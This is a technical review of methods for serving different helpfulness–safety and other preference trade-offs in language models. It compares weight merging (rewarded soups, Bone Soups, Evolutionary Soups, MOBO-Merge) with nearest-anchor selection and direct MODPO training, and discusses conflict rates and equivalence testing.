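Rame and colleagues tested whether a merged model reaches the requested trade-off in their image-captioning experiment, where using the preference weights as merging coefficients worked about as well as searching for coefficients. The two rewards, BLEU and ROUGE, can conflict, since a short, precise caption can raise BLEU and lower ROUGE. But both count the words a caption shares with human-written ones, so the result is weak evidence about goals as different as helpfulness and harmlessness.

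### A comparison on goals that conflict more

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared rewarded soups with direct training on three tasks, using LLaMA-2-7B. For rewarded soups, they set the merging coefficients equal to the preference weights. For direct training, they trained a separate model at each of 11 weight settings for two objectives, or 21 for three. They rescaled each reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest averages that any method reached. The table gives the average weighted score, where higher is better.

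| Task | Objectives | Merging | Direct training | Settings where direct training scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Helpfulness, safety | 0.750 | 0.709 | 8 of 11 |
| Summary | Quality, faithfulness, similarity to the source | 0.665 | 0.659 | 13 of 21 |
| Assistant | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | 0.701 | 0.746 | 19 of 21 |

Direct training scored higher than merging in most settings on each of the three tasks. Merging still had the higher average on two of them because some direct training runs failed badly.

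The clearest example is Beaver with all the weight on safety. There, merging uses the safety anchor unchanged and direct training optimizes the same reward, so the two should score about the same, but the anchor scored 0.96 and the directly trained model 0.65. On Summary, the model trained for weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on similarity scored 0.46 at those weights, where the model trained on quality alone would have scored at least 0.80.

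Each direct-training result comes from a single run, whereas the merging results are averages over three seeds. The averages for Beaver and Summary therefore don't show that merging matches direct training done well. On Assistant, where the direct runs were more reliable, merging scored 0.045 lower on average than direct training.

Merging also has to improve on its own anchors, and on Beaver it often didn't. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the merge scored 0.651. The safety anchor, whose safety score was 0.96, would score at least $0.7\times0.96=0.672$ even if its helpfulness were zero. By the same calculation, an unchanged anchor beats the merge at six of the nine settings that weight both objectives. A user who wanted a moderate answer might still prefer the merge, despite its lower weighted score.

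### Where a requested weight lands

Xie and colleagues measure what they call controllability. They compare the models for every pair of requested weightings and report the share of pairs in which, on every objective, the model with the higher weight also scores higher.

Rewarded soups had a controllability score of 0.84 on helpfulness against harmlessness, so about nine of the 55 pairs of settings were in the wrong order. It scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the other five pairs of objectives. However, controllability measures only order. If nearly all the change in behaviour happened between weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the score could still be 1.00.

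Something close to that happened on Beaver. Kong and colleagues report two scores for each model: the weighted sum and the Tchebyshev score, which is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal on any one objective:

$$\max_i\; w_i(1-r_i)$$

With two objectives, these two numbers are enough to estimate both rewards. For the merge at 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the weighted sum is 0.586 and the largest shortfall is 0.352. If the shortfall is in safety, the safety score is $1-0.352/0.4=0.12$ and the helpfulness score is $(0.586-0.4\times0.12)/0.6=0.90$. The equations can also be solved with the shortfall in helpfulness, but that would put the merge above the front of Kong and colleagues' own method, which doesn't fit their description of the results.

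| Weight on helpfulness | Merged model: helpfulness, safety | Direct training: helpfulness, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16, 0.86 | 0.18, 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.92, 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.95, 0.06 | 0.94, 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.97, 0.05 | 0.99, 0.06 |

At these four settings, using the preference weights as the merging weights gave almost the same results as direct training. Both methods jump from a cautious model to a permissive one between weights of 0.3 and 0.6, so the jump comes from the objective and not from merging. A user who moves the weight from 0.6 to 0.8 would hardly notice a difference with either method.

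Merging did well near the two ends, but direct training did better in between. Direct training scored 0.737 against merging's 0.555 at a weight of 0.4, and 0.592 against 0.517 at 0.5. However, each directly trained model came from a single run.

Linear mode connectivity fails here too. It requires the merge at 0.6 to score at least $0.4\times0.96=0.38$ on safety, but it scores about 0.12. This merge is close to the directly trained model, so a merge can violate linear mode connectivity and still be about right for the requested weights.

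Kong and colleagues argue that using the preference weights as merging coefficients hurts performance. They generated responses with many different coefficients, picked the best coefficients for each prompt, and compared the results with those from using the preference weights for every prompt. Picking coefficients for each prompt improved results by up to 13.1% on Beaver, 19.3% on Assistant and 24.7% on Summary.

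These gains overstate the landing error because picking the best of many responses raises the score even when the coefficients were already right. For example, with all the weight on helpfulness, the preference weights already give the anchor trained for helpfulness, yet picking per prompt still gained 6.4%. A cleaner test would compare the preference weights with the best single set of coefficients for all prompts, but Kong and colleagues don't report that comparison.

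### Training the anchors on mixed rewards

*Personalized Soups*, another method from 2023, also merges anchors that each learn from one reward. Xie and colleagues argue that this design is the weakness of both methods, because an anchor trained without regard to the other objectives may be a poor ingredient for a compromise. Their Bone Soups method trains every anchor on a mixture of all the rewards. Each anchor gives one objective a weight of $\beta$ and divides the rest equally among the others. With two objectives, the reward weights form the matrix

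$$B=\begin{pmatrix}\beta & 1-\beta\\ 1-\beta & \beta\end{pmatrix}$$

where each column belongs to one anchor. To serve preference weights $w$, the method finds the coefficients that combine the anchors' reward weights into $w$:

$$\lambda=B^{-1}w,\qquad \lambda_1=\frac{w_1-(1-\beta)}{2\beta-1},\qquad \lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$$

Tsoi and Dönmez use this formula for a target between two neighbouring anchors, but Bone Soups also applies it to targets outside that range. With $\beta=0.6$, the anchors are at 0.6 and 0.4, so a target of 0.5 gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. A target of 0.8 gives 2 and −1, which moves from the second anchor to the first and then the same distance beyond it.

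Going beyond the anchors carries some risk. The table gives the regret in the earlier one-parameter example, which had two quadratic rewards, the second four times as sensitive as the first. The single-reward anchors are merged using the preference weights as coefficients, and the mixed anchors using coefficients from Bone Soups' formula.

| Weight on second reward | Single-reward anchors | Anchors at 0.4 and 0.6 |
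|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | under 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.027 |

Mixed anchors remove most of the error for compromises but introduce error for users who care about a single objective. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, though, the extrapolated models also did better at the extremes, which they attribute to more stable training. When they ran PPO on factuality alone, the KL divergence rose quickly and they had to stop early. A mixed reward gave better factuality despite putting less weight on it.

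The first experiments used T5-large, a much smaller model than LLaMA-7B, to write long answers to questions. Hypervolume here is the area under the front, so higher is better.

| Objectives | Bone Soups ($\beta=0.6$) | Rewarded soups | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

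The last column makes direct training look worse than it was. Its fronts had only two or three points, while the merged fronts had nine to eleven, and extra points on a front always add area. Xie and colleagues conclude from the plots as well as the areas that Bone Soups comes close to direct training on factuality and relevance and surpasses it on the other two pairs. With all three objectives, Bone Soups dominated direct training, which in turn dominated rewarded soups, so single-reward anchors did not reach the front. Across three training seeds, Bone Soups consistently beat rewarded soups and stayed close to direct training.

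The experiments on LLaMA-2 7B compare Bone Soups only with other methods that avoid training a model for each trade-off. These include MOD, which combines the anchors' outputs during generation, and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts the desired reward scores in the prompt.

| Objectives | Bone Soups | Rewarded soups | MOD | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
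| Helpfulness, humour | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness, preference score (Reddit) | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 |

Bone Soups clearly beat rewarded soups on all three, but the table includes no directly trained models, so it's unclear how much room for improvement was left. Part of the lead may come from an extra step after merging, in which Xie and colleagues move the parameters 10% to 50% further from the starting model, choosing the amount on validation data. They describe this step only for their own method.

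A better Pareto front didn't always mean better control over the trade-off. On helpfulness and harmlessness, controllability rose from 0.84 with rewarded soups to 1.00 with Bone Soups. But on the three question-answering pairs, Bone Soups scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.93, while rewarded soups scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98.

The coefficients matter as much as the anchors. When Xie and colleagues kept the mixed anchors but used the preference weights as coefficients, the results were worse than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs. With anchors at 0.4 and 0.6, a user who puts all the weight on one objective would then get the anchor that gives it a weight of only 0.6, so the full range of preferences would cover only a fifth of the range of trade-offs.

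Bone Soups needs as many full training runs as rewarded soups, plus a search for $\beta$. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training the anchors for 20% of the usual steps each time. For two objectives, that adds $3\times2\times0.2=1.2$ full runs, raising the total from 2 to 3.2. They chose 0.6 from the short runs for all three question-answering pairs. After full training, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were each best for one pair, but 0.6 was never more than 0.03 behind the best. All eight other reward matrices they tried also ranked above rewarded soups, so mixing the rewards at all seems to matter more than the exact mixture.

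### Searching for the merging coefficients

A developer who already has anchors can improve the merge by searching for better coefficients. With one coefficient, testing a grid of values is enough. A merge can also use different coefficients in different groups of layers, and a grid then becomes too large. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, propose a search called MOBO-Merge:

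1. Evaluate a few starting merges, along with the unmerged models.
2. For each objective, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untested coefficients and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Evaluate the merge with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, then refit the predictions and repeat.

The experiments merged models specialized in following instructions, mathematics and, in half the tests, code. The search used 30% of each benchmark, and results were measured on the other 70%. The table compares using one set of coefficients for the whole model with using a separate set for each of four blocks of layers. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

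| Model and skills | One set, guided search | One set, random search | Four blocks, guided search | Four blocks, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two skills | 0.0659 | 0.0664 | 0.0737 | 0.0677 |
| Qwen3-4B, three skills | 0.0131 | 0.0129 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two skills | 0.1036 | 0.1017 | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three skills | 0.0430 | 0.0367 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

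Guided search performed almost the same as random search for an ordinary two-model merge. It helped much more with four blocks, especially for three skills on Llama, where it more than doubled the hypervolume of random search. Across these two ways of merging and a third, TIES, which drops small parameter changes and resolves sign conflicts, guided search beat random search in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, it also used slightly more evaluations, with 100 search steps plus 4 to 18 starting points, against 100 evaluations for random search.

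Using separate coefficients for each block can improve the front itself, because it allows merges that a single set can't produce. With guided search, separate coefficients for four blocks beat a single set in every row, by 2% for two skills on Llama and by 47% for three skills.

The experiment has no directly trained baseline, so it doesn't show how close the merges came to the best possible front. It also combines skills rather than preferences, and skills don't always conflict. In one Qwen run, some merges beat both source models at both following instructions and mathematics.

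A search of this kind could also solve the landing problem, because the developer can look up the best merge for each request in the resulting list of measured merges. Agarwal and colleagues name the amount of evaluation required as the main practical limit. Each step requires building a merged model and running it on every benchmark, though the developer can then reuse the same list for every user.

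### Coefficients that depend on the input

A fixed merge uses the same coefficients for a request to plan a holiday and a request to hack a network. Kong and colleagues argue that the merge can give the helpfulness anchor more weight for the holiday request, because the answer is likely to be harmless anyway. Their method, Evolutionary Soups, keeps the single-reward anchors as separate adapters. A small gating network with about a million parameters uses the model's internal state at each layer to set how much each adapter contributes there.

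An evolutionary search finds the gating networks. It starts with 20 or 40 random networks. Each round creates new ones by recombining and perturbing the existing ones, scores all the networks on a fresh sample of prompts, and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. For a given request, the provider picks the gating network with the best measured score, which is best-score selection applied to mixing rules instead of whole models.

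| Task | Evolutionary Soups | Rewarded soups | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.709 |
| Summary | 0.730 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Assistant | 0.732 | 0.701 | 0.746 |

The method beat rewarded soups on all three tasks. It beat direct training on the two tasks where direct runs had failed badly, and on Assistant it closed about two thirds of the gap to direct training. Kong and colleagues say the remaining gap is structural, because mixing frozen anchors can't produce behaviour outside their span.

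Adapting to the prompt may not be the main source of the gain. On Beaver, a variant whose gating network produced one set of coefficients per prompt and used it at every layer scored 0.7504, almost the same as the 0.7498 of rewarded soups, which does not adapt to the prompt. The gain on LLaMA-2 therefore appeared only when the coefficients could also differ between layers. On Qwen2-7B, the full method scored 0.8057 and the single-set variant 0.8042, so varying the coefficients between layers added little there.

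Part of the lead also comes from the selection step. Kong and colleagues picked the best gating network for each request, while rewarded soups always used the preference weights as coefficients. If rewarded soups could also use an unchanged anchor whenever that scored higher, its Beaver average would rise to at least 0.755.

Selecting models by weighted score can give different trade-off requests the same model. On Beaver, as the weight on helpfulness goes from 0 to 0.3, the score of Evolutionary Soups falls by 0.090 at every step. A single fixed model would produce this pattern, because its weighted score changes linearly with the weight. The same pattern appears between 0.7 and 1.0. It appears that eight of the eleven requests get one of two extreme models, and only those at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 get something in between.

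The evolutionary search took 30 GPU hours on Beaver, 120 on Summary and 200 on Assistant. The anchors took another 25, 50 and 77. A direct run took about 10, 15 and 24 GPU hours on the same tasks, so the search alone used about as much compute as three direct runs on Beaver and eight on each of the others. It saves compute compared with training at all 11 or 21 settings, but not for a provider who needs only a few.

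### Does merging miss the non-convex parts of the front?

Kong and colleagues say one limitation of current methods is that weighted sums can't reach non-convex parts of the front, and they designed Evolutionary Soups partly to overcome it. This limitation applies to every directly trained model in these comparisons, but not to merging in general.

In the earlier example, the balanced model E never has a higher weighted score than both extreme models, A and C, whatever the weights. If A and C are the anchors, merging them equally could still produce a model that scores the same as E, because averaging parameters doesn't involve maximizing a weighted sum. The provider would rule out that merge only if it then chose among the merges by weighted score.

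In the Beaver results, for example, the merge with a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness scored lower than the unchanged safety anchor when both were scored with the merge's weights. Selection by weighted score would have rejected that merge, but a provider who uses the preference weights as merging weights would serve it.

Kong and colleagues cite the Tchebyshev score as evidence that their method, Evolutionary Soups, covers non-convex regions. Unlike a weighted sum, this score can favour a balanced model in a non-convex region over two extreme ones. Lower is better, and Evolutionary Soups averaged 0.135 on Beaver, against 0.190 for rewarded soups. It also scored better on the other two tasks. But a front that is better everywhere would also improve this score, whatever its shape.

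Another comparison by Kong and colleagues is evidence against non-convexity as the main explanation. They compared evolution with a gating network trained by gradient descent on a weighted sum. A model in a non-convex region never has the highest weighted score, so if those regions were the network's only handicap, it should do as well as evolution on weighted scores. On Beaver, the network scored 0.743 and evolution scored 0.776. Noisy or incomplete training would explain this gap better, and Kong and colleagues mention noise as a second cause.

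A direct test would be to train models on the Tchebyshev score, find some in a non-convex region and check whether any merge matches them. None of these papers reports such a test. A provider who wants balanced models can already choose among existing merges by their Tchebyshev scores, without further training.

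## What happened when both methods were tested against direct training?

Few experiments compare both merging and nearest-model selection with direct training on the same targets, but Tsoi and Dönmez ran one in 2026. On average, their merged models scored closer to the directly trained models than the nearest anchors did, but neither method reliably matched direct training. The experiment covered only one pair of objectives, with one training run per model. Three of the five directly trained models also scored worse than a neighbouring anchor on both objectives, which makes direct training a doubtful standard in this experiment.

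### Five targets on one pair of objectives

The comparison used the instruction-tuned model Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of answers to safety-related questions with separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters with MODPO on 9,000 response pairs for three epochs. They prepared a fine set of anchors, the six described earlier with helpfulness weights 0.2 apart, and a coarse set of three, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

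Direct training produced a separate model for each of the five targets. Selection used the anchor nearest the target from one of the two sets. Merging took an equal-weight average of the two fine anchors on either side of the target.

Each model answered the prompts from 700 validation pairs, which contain 665 different prompts. Validation data also determined which checkpoint to keep, so the test wasn't fully independent of training. The table gives the average Beaver reward for helpfulness, followed by the average Beaver cost, where lower is better.

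| Target | Direct training | Fine selection | Coarse selection | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −2.24, −2.37 | −2.24, −2.37 | −0.90, −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 0.99, 2.10 | 3.46, 7.94 | 1.41, 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 2.42, 5.82 | the direct model | 3.51, 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 4.47, 9.86 | 3.46, 7.94 | 5.09, 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 5.80, 11.76 | 8.48, 13.20 | 6.81, 12.42 |

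From the anchor at weight 0 to the one at weight 1.0, the reward rose by 10.7 points and the cost by 15.6. The weight therefore changed behaviour a great deal, so a poor reuse method could do clearly worse than direct training.

### How far each method was from direct training

Tsoi and Dönmez measure the absolute difference from the directly trained model, again for reward and then cost.

| Target | Fine selection | Coarse selection | Merging |
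|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.02, 4.90 | 2.02, 4.90 | 0.67, 2.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.25, 3.44 | 2.22, 2.40 | 0.17, 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.04, 2.12 | – | 0.05, 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.93, 0.73 | 0.08, 2.65 | 1.55, 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.05, 0.22 | 3.73, 1.23 | 2.06, 0.45 |
| Average without 0.5 | 1.06, 2.32 | 2.01, 2.79 | 1.11, 1.18 |
| 95% intervals that include zero | 2 of 10 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 10 |

Merging came very close to direct training on both reward and cost at 0.5. It came close only on reward at 0.3, and only on cost at 0.7 and 0.9. Fine selection came close on reward at 0.3 and on cost at 0.9. Coarse selection came close only on reward at 0.7, where its cost was 2.65 too low.

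The intervals come from resampling the 700 response pairs 10,000 times. Tsoi and Dönmez report how many intervals include zero but not the intervals themselves. If all the intervals were about equally wide, a width of roughly ±0.5 would fit the counts, since the interval around every gap up to 0.45 would include zero and the interval around every gap of 0.67 or more would not.

The published averages leave out the 0.5 target because the coarse set already contains a model trained there. Comparing merging with fine selection doesn't require leaving it out, and doing so removes the target where merging does best. Over all five targets, merging averages 0.90 on reward and 0.97 on cost, against 1.06 and 2.28 for fine selection, so merging is closer on both measures. In the published averages, fine selection is slightly closer on reward.

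Fine selection's results also depend on breaking ties towards the lower weight. If ties had gone to the higher weight, its average gaps without the 0.5 target would have been 2.10 on reward and 0.78 on cost. It would have been much worse than merging on reward and better on cost, the reverse of what Tsoi and Dönmez report.

### When the reused model is the better one

A gap measured this way counts every difference from the directly trained model as an error, even when the reused model is better. On both measures, the 0.6 anchor beat the model trained at 0.7, the 0.2 anchor beat the one trained at 0.1, and the 0.8 anchor beat the one trained at 0.9.

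Regret does account for the direction of a difference. In the table, a model's score is its reward weighted by the target, minus its cost weighted by the remainder, without the KL penalty. Regret is negative when the reused model scored higher than the directly trained one.

| Target | Fine selection | Coarse selection | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.21 | −4.21 | −2.47 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.01 | −0.87 |
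| 0.5 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | −0.87 | −0.74 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.97 | −3.23 | −1.81 |

By this measure, fine selection beat direct training at every target, and merging beat it at four of the five. At the 0.1 target, fine selection had both the largest gap and the largest advantage in the experiment, because it served a much safer model to a user who cares mostly about safety.

As before, negative regret points to imperfect training or to a mismatch between the Beaver scores and the training objective, so it doesn't show that reuse is better than direct training done well. A provider can use the gap to judge how well a method reproduces a particular model, and regret to judge how well it serves the user's stated preferences. The regret results give little reason to prefer merging to fine selection.

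On both measures, every merged model scored within about 0.4 of the average of its two anchors. Most of the gap between merging and direct training therefore comes from directly trained models that didn't score near that average. At 0.9, for example, the anchors averaged 7.14 on reward and their merge scored 6.81, while the directly trained model scored 4.75.

Choosing between the two anchors at random for each prompt would have done almost as well as merging. The average gaps, again excluding 0.5, would have been 1.21 on reward and 1.25 on cost, compared with 1.11 and 1.18 for merging. Average scores therefore can't show whether the merged models wrote moderate answers or answered some prompts like one anchor and some like the other.

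### Six anchors or three

Merging used only the fine set, which has twice as many models as the coarse set. Part of merging's lead over coarse selection comes from these extra models, so the fair comparison is with fine selection.

Even the comparison between fine and coarse selection provides little evidence about the effect of anchor density. At the 0.1 target, both sets supply the same model. At 0.9, the fine set supplies the 0.8 anchor and the coarse set supplies the 1.0 anchor, both 0.1 away. The fine anchor is closer only at 0.3 and 0.7, where its distance is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The average gaps at those two targets are 0.59 on reward and 2.09 on cost for the fine set, compared with 1.15 and 2.52 for the coarse set.

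Denser anchors should help both methods. If scores change smoothly with the weight, halving the spacing roughly halves selection's gap in scores and cuts merging's to about a quarter, until training noise hides any further gain. All five targets lie midway between neighboring anchors in the fine set, as far from an anchor as possible. If targets were spread evenly over the whole range, their average distance to the nearest fine anchor would be half as large, so the experiment probably makes selection look worse than it would be in use.

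Nobody merged the coarse anchors. If those merges also scored close to the weighted average of their anchors, the average gaps would be about 1.40 on reward and 1.32 on cost. That would be much better than coarse selection, and better than fine selection on the two measures combined, with half as many models. But merges may not stay close to that average when the anchors are farther apart. In Kong and colleagues' experiment on a similar task, merges of single-reward anchors switched abruptly from cautious to permissive.

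### Conflict rate on ten pairs

If changing the weight barely changed behaviour, every anchor would resemble every target and any reuse method would appear to work. A developer might be able to spot this before training from the conflict rate, which is calculated without any pair on which either objective is tied.

The following example has ten invented pairs. Each number is response A's score minus response B's.

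| Pair | Helpfulness | Concision | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | yes |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| 4 | −2 | +3 | yes |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | +2 | yes |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | no |
| 8 | −2 | −1 | no |
| 9 | 0 | +2 | left out (tie) |
| 10 | +1 | 0 | left out (tie) |

Six of the eight remaining pairs conflict, so the conflict rate is 75%. Reversing the second objective, so that longer responses count as better, swaps conflicts and agreements and lowers the rate to 25%. The same relation holds in the HelpSteer data, where the rate is 77.4% for concision and 22.6% for verbosity.

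On pair 7, response A has the higher weighted score at any weight. On pair 1, A wins only if the weight on helpfulness is above one third. The conflict rate is therefore the share of pairs whose winner depends on the weight, but it doesn't show at which weights the winner changes. In this example, all the changes happen between one third and two thirds, so moving the weight from 0.7 to 1.0 would change no winner despite the high conflict rate.

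Tsoi and Dönmez don't give a conflict rate for the data in their reuse experiment, but *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 53.8% for the same dataset.

### Does the conflict rate predict how much the weight matters?

In a separate experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with four other objectives from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback. They trained verbosity in both directions, making eight settings in total. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B on UltraFeedback, at weights from 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.9, with one seed per model. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers to 400 prompts.

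They didn't test merging or selection on these pairs, but their published scores allow a small test of selection. Suppose a provider serves the 0.2 model for a target of 0.4. The table shows how far its scores are from the directly trained model's, and the range between the highest and lowest scores across all trained weights. Each cell lists helpfulness first, then the second objective.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Gap at 0.4 | Range | Range with repetition control |
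|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.016, 0.015 | 0.034, 0.032 | 0.016, 0.014 |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.005, 0.002 | 0.027, 0.022 | 0.004, 0.004 |
| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.027, 0.028 | 0.043, 0.042 | 0.010, 0.013 |
| Honesty | 18.1% | 0.007, 0.006 | 0.040, 0.032 | 0.010, 0.005 |
| Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.029, 0.036 | 0.054, 0.088 | 0.010, 0.031 |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.020, 0.005 | 0.027, 0.016 | 0.007, 0.023 |
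| Verbosity | 22.6% | 0.002, 0.007 | 0.059, 0.039 | 0.022, 0.050 |
| Concision | 77.4% | 0.046, 0.054 | 0.123, 0.265 | 0.137, 0.248 |

The gap between selection and direct training should be judged against the range of scores across weights. Selection appears to work three times as well for correctness as for concision only because the weight hardly affects the scores for correctness. As a share of the range, the gap for correctness is about 47% on each objective, while for concision it is 37% on helpfulness and 20% on concision. In the reuse experiment, merging's average gaps were 10% of the range on reward and 8% on cost, compared with 10% and 15% for fine selection.

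The conflict rate correctly identifies concision as the setting where the weight matters most. Among the other settings, it predicts the weight's effect only weakly under ordinary greedy decoding, where its rank correlation with the second objective's range is 0.42 across the eight settings.

Repetition explains much of the mismatch. Several UltraFeedback models averaged more than 800 words per response, and over 95% of their responses repeated some four-token phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeated four-token sequences, the rank correlation rose to about 0.8. Eight settings are too few for a precise estimate, particularly because two of them use the same data in opposite directions.

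Repetition control also changes which objectives seem compatible. Under ordinary decoding, both scores improved over the reference model at every weight only for correctness and coherence. With repetition control, they did so in six of the eight settings, all except concision and truthfulness, although truthfulness has a conflict rate of only 19%.

Tsoi and Dönmez tried a second predictor, the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the reference model's answers. It was 0.98 for correctness and 0.91 for coherence, and both scores improved as predicted for each. For verbosity it was −0.16, yet both scores improved at every weight once repetition was controlled. They caution that controlling repetition also changes wording and content, and that one reward model produced all the scores, so an independent evaluator would have to confirm which objectives are compatible.

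### Retraining on conflicting and agreeing pairs

Tsoi and Dönmez examined the conflict rate more directly by splitting the jointly labelled pairs into those that conflict and those that agree. They kept the helpfulness comparisons fixed, retrained only the reward model for the second objective on each part, and then trained MODPO models at weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

The table shows the result for HelpSteer when training favoured concision. A lower verbosity score is better here.

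| Pairs used for the second reward model | Range of helpfulness | Range of verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| All jointly labelled pairs | 0.608 to 0.693 | 0.317 to 0.518 |
| The more helpful response is more verbose | 0.555 to 0.670 | 0.277 to 0.462 |
| The more helpful response is less verbose | 0.691 to 0.701 | 0.419 to 0.518 |

When helpfulness and concision agreed on every pair, helpfulness stayed high and changed by only 0.010 across the weights. When they disagreed on every pair, helpfulness changed by 0.115.

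Instruction-following on UltraFeedback showed the same pattern more weakly. The score varied by 0.016 across the weights when the reward model was trained on agreeing pairs, and by 0.069 when it was trained on conflicting pairs. The conflicting pairs still didn't produce a proper trade-off. At the two lowest weights, instruction-following was slightly above the reference model's score and helpfulness was slightly below it, but at the two highest weights both were below.

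Tsoi and Dönmez call these results descriptive, not causal, because the two parts differ in size and content. HelpSteer has about 12,100 pairs where the more helpful response is more verbose and about 3,500 where it is less verbose. Size may matter less on UltraFeedback. If these runs used the study's standard 300 steps of eight examples, each reward model saw 2,400 examples, fewer than either part contains. The content still differs, since pairs on which two related qualities conflict are probably unusual in other ways.

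To control for size, Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained MODPO models and merged models on two pairs of objectives, correctness with verbosity and helpfulness with harmlessness. Fewer conflicts generally gave better scores on both objectives but a narrower range of scores across the weights. This supports treating a low conflict rate as a warning, because one model may then serve everybody, and a small gap between a reuse method and direct training would be weak evidence that the reuse method works.

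### What would count as a match

Half of merging's intervals included zero, which Tsoi and Dönmez correctly describe as no detected difference rather than equivalence. A test on very few prompts would detect no difference between almost any two models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is nearly as good as the original, and recommends two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, and the models count as equivalent only if a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

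For the reuse experiment, a reasonable equivalence margin might be the change in score that a weight error of 0.05 would cause. Averaged over the range of weights, that is about 0.54 on reward and 0.78 on cost. If the 95% intervals are about ±0.5, the 90% intervals are about ±0.42. At the 0.9 target, merging's cost difference of 0.45 has a 95% interval that includes zero, but merging fails the equivalence test because the 90% interval, 0.03 to 0.87, extends past the 0.78 margin. Merging would pass on both measures only at the 0.5 target, and fine selection would not do so at any target.

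The margin for counting two methods as equivalent has to be fixed in advance because the result can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five ways of routing text through a language model's parts. With a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, five of the ten pairs of methods counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did.

An interval from resampling prompts also doesn't account for randomness in training. It covers only the two models tested, so it can't show whether another pair of runs would differ in the same way. In the routing study, this kind of interval showed a significant difference between two runs of the same design that differed only in their random seed.

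Other fine-tuning experiments show how large this randomness can be. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), LoRA runs with identical data and settings varied about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test items would explain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each setting, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. DPO may be steadier than some other methods, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that it generally reduced the variation between three seeds. None of these studies used MODPO or the Beaver scores, so their results can't be used as an error bar for the reuse experiment.

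The published scores allow a rough upper estimate of the noise between training runs. If scores changed in a straight line between neighbouring anchors, each directly trained model would score the average of the two anchors beside it, apart from noise. To explain the actual departures from that average, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.1 on both reward and cost. Merging's average gaps are also about 1.1, so noise that large could produce them even if merging were perfect. But the departures could also come from real curvature in the scores, and one seed per model isn't enough to separate the two.

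Repeating the runs would settle this, though it might take many. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $m$ the margin. If the true gap is zero and a merge scores the average of its anchors, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test requires about

$$n\approx 8.6\times\frac{1.5\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

repetitions of the target model and both anchors. With $\sigma=1.1$, that is 16 repetitions for a margin of 1 and 62 for a margin of 0.5. If half the apparent noise is really curvature, so that $\sigma=0.55$, four repetitions would be enough for a margin of 1.

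### Earlier comparisons on the same data

No one appears to have published a replication of Tsoi and Dönmez's comparison. Two earlier papers compared merging with MODPO, a direct training method, on the same safety dataset, and MODPO did better in both. Zhou and colleagues merged two DPO models, one trained only on helpfulness and one only on harmlessness. Models trained directly at six weights consistently gave a better front than the merges at both strengths of the KL penalty. Using LLaMA-2-7B and 500 test questions, Li and colleagues found that MODPO generally beat the same kind of merge.

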